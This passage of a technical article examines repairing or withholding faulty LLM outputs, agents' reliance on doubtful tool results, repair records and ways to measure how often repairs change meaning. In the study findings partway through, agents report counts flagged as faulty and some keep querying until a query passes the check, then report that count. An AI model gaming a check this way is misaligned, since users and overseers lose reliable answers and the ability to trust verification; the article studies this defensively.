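When part of the database didn't respond, repair gave 34 wrong answers, compared with 20 when the harness did nothing. This may be because a recount takes several queries, each of which can miss records. With the paging fault, though, repair was right every time, whereas withholding threw away 27 correct counts. The numbers had the same "verified" label under both faults, so a user couldn't have known which to trust.

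Whether repair is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −λ. On the new faults, repair gave 38 more correct answers than withholding and 49 more wrong ones, so withholding is better if λ exceeds 38/49, or about 0.8. On the faults that the researchers had designed repair for, withholding is better only if λ exceeds 43.6. Someone who tests a repair rule only on the failures it was designed for can therefore greatly overestimate its value.

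The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B, to either refuse or repair after a failed check. Both versions of each model gave no wrong answers on the fault used in training. On other faults, the versions trained to refuse were wrong 6.7% and 8.7% of the time, while the versions trained to repair were wrong 45.3% and 42.0% of the time.

### What agents do with a value they know is doubtful

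A warning is a less drastic alternative to withholding the output because it leaves the decision to the agent. In this study, a warning worked well for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but made little difference to the other GPT-5.6 models or, on average, to the open-weight ones. The GPT-5.6 models have since been superseded. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the faults the check was designed for.

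| | No check | Warning | Warning and permission not to answer | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The agents noticed the warnings. In runs with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. This might help a person who reads the whole answer, but it won't help a program that extracts only the numerical result.

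In another test, a separate model received the check's evidence, judged each result, and passed its verdict to the agent. The model flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent still reported the flagged count.

After a warning, the open-weight models gave far fewer wrong answers when a short instruction allowed them to answer that the count was impossible to determine. Their error rate still ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. With the same instruction but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because a plausible number shows no sign of being faulty.

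Hiding the rejected count from the agent also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the rejected count visible. In that variant, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and about half of those came from agents that kept sending queries until a different query passed, then reported its count.

Withholding leaves more questions unanswered. If a quarter of the tasks had a fault, the open-weight models would answer 90% of all tasks without a check, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. On fault-free tasks, the open-weight models were right 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard. The warning did reduce correct answers on these tasks for the three GPT-5.6 models, from 92.1% to 71.8%.

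### Labels that help and labels that don't

Other studies also find that agents rely heavily on what a tool returns. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. Fourteen models gave the wrong answer 68.0% of the time on average. Across searches and calculations, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value.

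The researchers then labelled the altered search results and told six of the models to consider the labels. Marking the reliability as "Low" reduced the share of wrong answers from 75.4% to 70.3%. A general quality label on a repaired output may reduce errors just as little.

More specific wording can work much better. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a historical archive's research assistant, whose tools worked but returned misleading descriptions of their results. One search matched 4,772 documents but returned only 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries rewrote such messages and counted how often three models made unsupported claims.

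| What the original message left out | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That the list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Some of the rewritten messages also included instructions for the model, such as to check a page before citing it, so the added facts may not account for the whole improvement.

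A label may help mainly when it gives the agent something true to report instead, which would explain these results. An agent that reads "the first 20 of 4772" can report the real total, but one that reads "Low", or learns only that a count is wrong, has no better answer to give unless someone has told it that it may decline. The identifier results also fit this explanation. Users asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. The rewritten message labelled the document number correctly but didn't state that the scan number was missing, and only 7 of 120 answers mentioned this. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

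Asking another model to check the answer doesn't help if a repair has removed the evidence. Jeffries showed three models 30 false answers about coverage, totals and estimates, next to the tool's message. The models accepted all 30 every time with the original messages and rejected all 30 every time with the rewritten ones. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a shortened list can't tell that a rule dropped some of the items.

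None of this research tested labels on repaired model outputs, or how people respond to them, so applying it to repair is an inference. A label such as "repaired" probably offers little protection if the doubtful value stays in its usual field. The software should keep a guess out of that field, state exactly what is missing or changed, and offer an acceptable next step, such as asking the customer. It should never call a repaired value "verified" just because the value passed a check.

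### Success rates that rise without better answers

Repair also affects the figures that developers use to judge a system. Suppose that outputs that pass the first time are wrong 5% of the time and repaired ones are wrong 40% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 outputs pass and a rule repairs the other 100, the system sends out 85 wrong answers. If a bad prompt change then reduces the number that pass to 600, the rule repairs 400 and the system sends out 190 wrong answers. A dashboard that tracks the percentage of valid outputs shows 100% in both cases.

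Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, give a real example of how much parsing can change the share of usable responses. They asked models to choose among 300 airports as travel destinations and give each choice a probability, in JSON. With a simple parser, 3 of 20 responses (15%) from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were usable. All 20 were usable after the team wrote a parser that could also extract JSON fragments from other text and, if that failed, read phrases such as "Travel Probability: 0.15".

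The new parser accounts for only part of the rise from 15% to 100%, because Huang and colleagues also raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 so that fewer responses would be cut off. The 15% is how often a simple program could use the model's answers, while the 100% is the result of the model, the larger limit and the new parser together. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the model got better at following the format. The team reports both figures, which is good practice.

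Another repair in the same study rescaled the probabilities in each response to add up to 1. They should have done so already, but in a sample of 180 responses from nine models, only 40% had a sum between 0.95 and 1.05. For the small Llama model, the median sum was 1.29, and at that sum a stated probability of 15% becomes 11.6%. Rescaling keeps the order of the destinations and the ratios between their probabilities. But it assumes that the model overstated every destination's probability by the same factor, and the rescaled output no longer shows that the original numbers were inconsistent. Fallback defaults in experiments can distort results similarly.

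Strict parsing, by contrast, can make a capable model look weak. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, models had to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. On open-ended mathematics problems, the extraction rule failed on more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% from Qwen-3 32B. Llama's measured accuracy was 30.4 percentage points too low, and failed extraction accounted for 29.0 of those points. The model fell about 13 places in a ranking of 36 models.

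Tolerant parsing is reasonable when testing whether a model can do mathematics, but a test of whether a program can use the model's replies should also count format failures. A dashboard can show both results by reporting the shares of outputs that passed unchanged, passed after repair, and failed.

Outputs that parse without repair may still have empty fields. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used models to judge code comments. One judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, nearly always produced valid JSON, but when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, more than 60% of its Polish responses and more than 80% of its Dutch ones had empty fields. A repair rule that fills gaps with an empty list creates the same kind of output, which is counted as a success in a parsing rate.

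Labels for an agent's behaviour can mislead too. In Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results. Often a model replaced the bad number without using the calculator again. This stopped the error, but the software recorded that the model had not checked the result. A dashboard should let people open the original output behind each label to check whether the label fits.

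### How tolerance hides faults

A repair step keeps a system running, so nobody complains to the person who could fix the cause. Internet engineers have argued about this problem for years. Thomson and Schinazi explain that some engineers read the old advice to be liberal in accepting input as permission to process a faulty message according to what its sender probably meant. Deterministic repair does the same with a model's output. Thomson and Schinazi conclude that such tolerance is "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios", although software must still withstand defects and attacks. It can do this without accepting faulty messages.

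The damage can build up gradually. Suppose a schema for exam results can't record a missing score, so the model writes "N/A" and a repair rule changes it to 0. The developer sees no errors and leaves the schema alone. A second team uses the same model without the rule, gets an error, and writes its own rule that drops the record. The teams now calculate different averages, and each has built reports on its own. If the first "N/A" had caused a visible error, the developer could have changed the schema to allow null that day.

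Thomson and Schinazi recommend active maintenance of protocols, which means continually revising specifications and software to remove ambiguity. This should be easier for output repair, because one team often controls the prompt, the schema and the repair rules, while a change to an internet protocol may need the agreement of many organizations. But the team has to know that the fault exists.

The SilentGuard study gives direct evidence that rejecting faulty input can lead to better answers. The researchers sent requests with misnamed filters to 15 public research APIs. Five returned an error, while the other ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned a count of every record. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

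Agents then used nine of the tolerant APIs with documentation that had one filter name slightly wrong. They reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a correct one in 3.5%. When the harness rejected unknown filter names before sending the request, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose to 70.8%. The rejection message listed the permitted names, so agents could usually find the right one. They did worse with APIs such as UniProt, where the filter belongs inside a longer search expression and the list didn't show how to write it.

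A program can keep making safe repairs as long as it counts them. If a repair rule normally runs on 1% of outputs and suddenly runs on 12%, something has changed in the model, the prompt or the source data. The developer should get an alert, even if every repair is harmless.

### A repair record

To make this possible, the software should create a record for every repair. It needs at least five things: the original value, the new value, the rule, the reason, and a status that travels with the output. Suppose an office manager writes that approximately 50 people will come to a staff lunch, and a model turns the email into an order for a caterer. The schema requires a whole number of guests, but the model writes "approximately 50". A rule proposes 50, and the record looks like this:

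```json
{
  "status": "needs_confirmation",
  "data": {"event": "Staff lunch", "date": "2026-06-12"},
  "repairs": [
    {
      "field": "guests",
      "original": "approximately 50",
      "new": 50,
      "rule": "keep_first_number, version 3",
      "reason": "The schema requires a whole number",
      "status": "guess"
    }
  ]
}
```

The number 50 appears only in the repair record, so a program that reads `data` can't order 50 meals by accident. The caterer's staff can see both the original words and the proposed number and can call the office manager.

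If the next recipient is an AI agent, it should get a shorter version saying only that the number of guests is missing and that the agent should ask for it. Agents in the SilentGuard study often used doubtful numbers when they could see them, so it is safer to keep the proposed 50 only in the log.

The status should tell the recipient what it may do with the value. Four statuses cover most cases:

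| Status | Meaning | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The original had only one plausible reading | Use the value normally |
| Sourced | The program copied the value from an independent source, which the record names | Use the value and keep the reference |
| Guess | Nothing settled the value | Show it as a guess, and take only actions that someone can undo |
| Confirmed | A named person checked the value | Use the value normally |

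A repair rule may set any status except "confirmed".

The status also has to carry over to anything a program calculates from the value. If the price of €12 per meal is a guess, the €600 total for 50 guests is a guess too. Jeffries found that this is easy to miss. One rewritten message marked a page as an estimate but also gave the page's archive number, which came from the same estimate. Some models reported the archive number as certain.

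When a rule drops items from a list, the record should also state how many items arrived and how many remain. When a rule redacts personal data, the record should point to a log that only authorized people can open, because copying the original into the record would undo the redaction. A label may not be enough for identifiers, given how often models ignored the one in Jeffries's test. If document and scan numbers have different formats, such as D-1064 and S-1064, the validator can reject a document number in a field for scans.

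Developers can also use the records to count repairs by rule for the dashboard and to sample repaired outputs for checking. None of this works if a later program copies only the data. Every schema the output passes through should therefore require the status field, so that an output without it fails validation.

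## Measuring how often repairs alter meaning

The alteration rate is the share of repaired outputs whose meaning the repair changed. No one appears to have published this rate for deterministic repairs in a deployed system, so developers who want it have to measure it themselves.

The largest set of figures on deployed repair comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models. *Response Healing* (Atallah, 2025) reports how much of the models' JSON was valid before and after automatic syntax repair, which fixes faults such as missing closing brackets. For DeepSeek Chat v3.1, repair raised the valid share from 82.54% to 97.39% of 196,000 requests, or about 29,000 more outputs. OpenRouter stored none of the texts, so nobody can count how many of these repairs changed the output's meaning.

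Yang and colleagues measured changes in real use, but to commands being passed to a program rather than to repaired outputs. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text.

General error rates don't measure how often repairs alter meaning. The rates of valid but wrong outputs in Ray's *The Constraint Tax* include the models' own mistakes. Rorris and colleagues' redaction program altered 2.8% of clinical terms, but that figure doesn't give the share of documents altered.

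### Four rates to keep apart

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day. Repair rules run on 3,000 of them, and 2,940 of those then pass the validator. People who check every output find that the rules changed the meaning of 150, all of which passed and are now wrong. Another 4,990 outputs passed with mistakes made by the model itself.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Repaired outputs / all outputs | 3,000 / 100,000 = 3% |
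| Pass rate after repair | Repaired outputs that pass / repaired outputs | 2,940 / 3,000 = 98% |
| Alteration rate | Repaired outputs with a changed meaning / repaired outputs | 150 / 3,000 = 5% |
| Valid-but-wrong rate | Outputs that pass and are wrong / all outputs | 5,140 / 100,000 = 5.14% |

The valid-but-wrong rate is a poor measure of the repair rules, because most wrong outputs never needed repair. If the developer prevented all 150 alterations, the rate would fall only to 4.99%.

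A repair rule can raise the pass rate by changing the meaning of more outputs, so a developer who compares only pass rates may choose the rule that alters more of them. Suppose 100 food orders lack a usable number for the quantity. In 60 the model wrote a word such as "two", and in the other 40 it left the field empty. One rule converts the words to numbers and lets the other orders fail, so 60% pass and none change meaning. A second rule also inserts 1 in the empty fields. All 100 orders then pass, but if 25 of those 40 customers wanted a different number, the alteration rate is 25%.

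ottema's *StructFix* is a small model trained to repair structured output. Its headline score, 96.3%, is the share of its outputs that satisfy the schema. In one example from the documentation, the broken output contains a result but no status, and the model fills in "success", although the schema also permits "error" and "pending". This repair would count towards the 96.3% even if the missing status had been "error". ottema advises against using the model for high-stakes corrections without human validation.

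Running the repaired output gives better evidence than validating it. *ContractRL* did both in tests where a trained model repaired tool calls. It reports that when a call had one faulty field, 96.7% of repaired calls satisfied the schema and 91.3% succeeded in a simulated environment. The schema pass rate therefore overstated how often the repaired calls worked, although the gap doesn't measure how often repairs changed meaning, since a faithfully repaired call can still fail.

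### Procedure one: damage correct outputs

If a developer starts with correct outputs and breaks them deliberately, the intended output is known in every case. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect outputs that passed without repair and that someone has checked against the source.
2. Damage each one in a known way, such as deleting a comma, cutting off the end, changing 2 to "two" or removing a required field.
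3. Keep only the damaged outputs that the validator rejects, because the others would never reach the repair rule.
4. Run the repair rule.
5. Compare the result with the original field by field, and count the outputs that match, those that differ and those that the rule left invalid.

*RepairFormer* (Paul, King and Shokri, 2026) used a similar procedure on files in six formats, including JSON. It compared its own trained model with other tools, including DDMax, which deletes parts of a file until a parser accepts it. On a benchmark from earlier research, DDMax made 98% of the files valid, but those files kept 81% of their original content on average. The trained model made 88% valid and kept 94% of the content.

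The 81% and 94% come from edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get back to the original. Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a missing colon makes `{"id": 17, "status" "active"}` invalid, and a deletion tool reduces it to `{"id": 17}`. This loses 20 of the original's 30 characters, so recovery is 33%. If the same record were part of a 2,000-character file, recovery would be 99%, although the status would still be missing. A field-by-field comparison finds one missing field in both cases.

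The comparison should ignore differences that the receiving program ignores, such as the order of fields. Yang and colleagues found that comparing commands as plain text wrongly marked 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed, so they compared how the receiving program parsed them. The test values should also differ from the repair rule's defaults, because a rule that always inserts 1 will appear correct if every order in the test is for one portion.

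A developer can run this procedure thousands of times before release, but the overall result depends on the mix of damage in the test. Suppose a rule for missing commas never changes meaning and a rule for cut-off lists does so 60% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each gives an alteration rate of 30%. If only one real repair in ten involves a cut-off list, the true rate is 6%. The developer should therefore calculate a rate for each kind of damage and weight it by how often that damage occurs in the logs. The mix can also affect how often a tool produces valid files. DDMax, for example, did so for 98% of files on the first benchmark but only 36% on Paul and colleagues' own, which contains more double errors and cut-off files.

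The procedure also misses failures that nobody thought to include. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found 49 wrong repairs marked as verified for this reason. Random damage also affects easy and hard inputs equally, whereas real failures often cluster. For example, a patient with 15 allergies is more likely to get a cut-off list than a patient with one.

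When a real output is cut off, rerunning the model with a higher token limit can show what the repair lost. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had nine fine-tuned models list the medical terms in sentences from case reports. If a list broke off, a rule kept the complete entries and closed the brackets. The rule repaired 2,233 of 11,691 outputs (19.1%) with a limit of 900 tokens, and 92 (0.8%) with limits of 2,600 or 4,096.

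The higher limits raised the models' average F1 by 0.052 to 0.085. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted terms that are right with the share of correct terms found. The models found more of the correct terms, so the shorter lists had been valid but incomplete. This is good evidence that closing cut-off lists did harm, but an average over all outputs can't show how many lists lost terms.

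### Procedure two: judge real repairs

The second procedure uses failures that actually happened. The developer stores the raw text and the source alongside each repair record, then draws a random sample for each rule. People answer two questions about each case:

- Does the repaired output mean the same as the model's raw text, as far as anyone can tell?
- Does the repaired output agree with the source?

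Both questions are necessary. Suppose a customer asks for two portions. If the model writes "three" and a rule converts this to 3, the repair is faithful but the output is wrong. If the customer wanted one portion and the model writes "two", a rule that inserts 1 changes the meaning, and the output is right only by luck. The judges also need a "can't tell" option, and the developer should report how often they use it.

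In *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for interpreting recordings of brain activity, a model converted free-form reports about sleep into JSON. An independent auditor then checked whether the JSON matched each report, not whether the report was medically correct. The auditor agreed with the parser in 10,158 of 10,250 cases (99.1%). That figure covers one model-based parser on one part of the benchmark, so it is not an estimate for repair rules, but comparing the output with the original is the right check for them too.

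Measuring each repair rule separately matters because the overall error rate can be low even when a rarely used rule often fails. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 replies in which 0.9% of extracted answers were false positives. It also breaks down extraction success by parsing strategy. If a fallback had handled only 25 of the 500 replies and caused all the false positives, its error rate would have been about 18%.

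A repair's effect can depend as much on the type of input as on the repair rule. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict JSON parser rejected 58.3% of one model's verdicts on whether claims were true. A more tolerant parser, which took the first true-or-false label anywhere in the reply, reduced this to 1.9% and raised overall accuracy from 85.68% to 90.17%. But accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50% on true claims that stayed true after the researchers reworded or otherwise changed them, a drop that a sample ignoring the type of claim would have missed.

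When a model stops halfway through a list, judges can use the source to find what should have come next, but not what the model would have written. They may blame the repair for a missing entry that the model would have omitted anyway. The procedure also finds errors only after the system has sent them out, and it requires storing raw text that may contain personal data. A company can limit the privacy risk by keeping only the sampled cases and deleting them after review.

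A quicker check is to turn a rule off and see which results change. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) describes a parser that could fall back on the last valid answer letter in a reply. Without this fallback, the parser could classify 957 of 1,620 debates, and 55 of those (5.75%) changed outcome category. This measures how much the conclusions depend on the rule, but not which reading was right. The other 663 debates, which the parser could not classify without the fallback, may have depended on it more.

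### How many repairs to check

Checking a random sample of all outputs is wasteful. With 100,000 outputs a day and a repair rate of 3%, a sample of 300 contains about nine repaired outputs. If 10% of repairs alter meaning, repair changes the meaning of 300 outputs a day, but a sample with nine repairs has a 39% chance (0.9<sup>9</sup>) of containing no altered outputs.

It is better to sample 300 repaired outputs. If the judges find no alterations, the 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean sample of *n* repairs would occur only 5% of the time:

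(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If judges check 300 repairs and find none that changed the meaning, the upper bound on the rate of altered outputs is about 1%. At 3,000 repairs a day, up to 30 outputs a day could still be altered, or about 11,000 a year. To lower the bound to one altered output a day, the judges would have to check about 9,000 repairs and find no changes in meaning.

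The next table divides the 3,000 repairs among three invented rules.

| Rule | Repairs a day | Checked | Altered in the sample | Estimated altered a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing comma | 2,700 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Close a cut-off list | 240 | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Insert a default | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The judges found that 80 of the 260 repairs they checked, or 31%, altered the output's meaning. But risky repairs make up a far larger share of this sample than of the repairs the system normally makes. The last column corrects for this and gives 150 altered outputs among 3,000 repairs, or 5%.

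The comma rule accounts for much of the remaining uncertainty. Finding no altered outputs in a sample of 100 is still consistent with an alteration rate of up to 3%, which would be 81 altered outputs a day. Procedure one can reduce this uncertainty with little effort, because a program can remove commas from thousands of outputs, repair them, and compare the results with the originals. The judges' time is better spent on defaults and cut-off lists.

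### Counting correct answers that a repair breaks

A repair step can improve average accuracy while making some correct answers wrong. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) therefore counts both the errors a repair fixes and the correct answers it breaks.

In the study, one model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test and got 58 wrong. A fixed set of checks flagged 508 of the answers as risky. A stronger model then wrote up to three new solutions for each flagged answer, and deterministic gates decided whether one of them could replace the original. One gate required an equation in the solution to support the final answer. Because a model wrote the repairs, the results don't give an error rate for deterministic repair.

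| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded repair, main run | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |
| Guarded repair, three reruns | 19, 13 and 12 | 0, 1 and 2 | 97.04%, 96.51% and 96.36% |
| Same gates and number of calls, without the original solution | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| Stronger model solves every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |

Solving everything again lowered accuracy from the original 95.60%, even with a stronger model. The gates prevented most of this damage but also rejected useful repairs. The stronger model wrote a correct solution for 25 of the 58 wrong answers, and the gates accepted 17 of these.

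In the main run, the system broke no correct answers. Xia divides by all 1,319 problems to get an upper bound of 0.23%, which is the risk to an average problem. The risk per replacement should be calculated from the 20 answers the system replaced, and zero broken answers out of 20 is consistent with a rate of up to about 14%. Over the four runs, 3 of 78 replacements (3.8%) broke a correct answer, as did 12 of 396 (3.0%) on four samples from a second set of problems, ASDiv. These percentages are rough because the runs reuse problems.

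The same count works for deterministic repairs if someone has checked the source. For each field, the developer records whether the value was right before and after the repair. If an order for two portions contains "two" and the repair changes it to 1, that counts as a broken value, even if the repair step fixed ten other orders.

### Testing the check that accepts repairs

If a gate decides which repairs to keep, developers can test it with repairs known to be wrong. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) did this in *VerifiQuant* for a system that calculates financial results from a library of formulas. When a question doesn't specify a convention that affects the calculation, the system may have to patch the formula's code. The gate runs the patch on five sets of inputs and accepts it only if the results change in the way the formula's description specifies.

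The researchers generated 906 faulty patches and excluded 27 that were mathematically equivalent to the correct ones. The checker rejected 859 of the other 879 (97.7%). Of the 20 it accepted, 10 changed nothing. Most of the wrongly accepted patches were for formulas with an "if" condition, where none of the five inputs triggered the part of the code that mattered.

Ko and colleagues warn that this result doesn't estimate how many faulty patches the checker would catch if a language model wrote them. One reason is the mix of faults. The 879 patches include 358 with forbidden function calls or oversized code, all of which the checker rejected. It rejected 96.2% of the rest, and 90.6% (29 of 32) of the patches that used the wrong variable. If a model's mistakes were mostly of that last kind, about one in eleven could get through.

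The number of wrong patches that reach users also depends on how many the gate receives. Out of 10,000 proposed patches, a gate that catches 97.7% of the wrong ones lets through about 12 if 5% are wrong and 69 if 30% are wrong. The test contained only wrong patches, so it didn't measure how many good ones the gate would reject.

### Setting an alarm for each rule

Checking samples takes days, but a program can count repairs immediately. For each rule, let *e* be the number of repairs expected today, which is the rule's usual repair rate multiplied by today's number of outputs. If failures are independent, the count will rarely exceed

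*e* + 3√*e*.

For the three rules above, the alarm would sound at about 2,856 missing commas, 286 cut-off lists or 83 defaults. If the number of defaults doubled from 60 to 120, the defaults alarm would sound, but the total number of repairs would rise only from 3,000 to 3,060. A single alarm for all repairs would not sound, because its level would be 3,164.

Failures are often not independent, since one batch of unusual documents can cause hundreds of them. If the formula produces too many false alarms, the developer can set the limits from several weeks of daily counts. For a rule that normally runs once or twice a week, looking at every case is simpler.

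A model update can change the repair rate suddenly. In Atallah's figures, 7.11% of Grok 4 Fast's outputs were invalid JSON before repair, compared with 1.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Across all the listed models, the share ranged from 0.01% to 17.46%. Customers may have used the models for different tasks, so these differences may not be due to the models alone. Changing a setting can also change the repair rate suddenly, as Han and colleagues' token limits did.

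Before an update, the developer can run the old and new models on the same saved inputs and compare the repair counts for each rule. The new model can then handle a small share of real requests. At 5% of traffic, or 5,000 outputs a day, the developer would expect 12 cut-off lists and set the alarm level at about 22. If the alarm sounds, the system should return errors instead of guesses until someone has read the raw outputs. Safe repairs, such as adding commas, can continue.

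The share of outputs that passed unchanged needs an alarm too, with every repaired output counted as a first-try failure, as in *Formwork*.

A sudden fall in repairs is also worth investigating, because the new model may be writing 0 instead of "N/A" for missing scores, and a 0 passes without repair. After every update, the judges should check a fresh sample for each rule.

Counting how often a repair runs doesn't show whether it has become less accurate. If a shop starts selling in Germany, a rule that deletes commas from prices may run as often as before but produce wrong values for German prices, which use commas as decimal points. The developer therefore needs to check a few repairs from each risky rule every day, even when no alarm has sounded.
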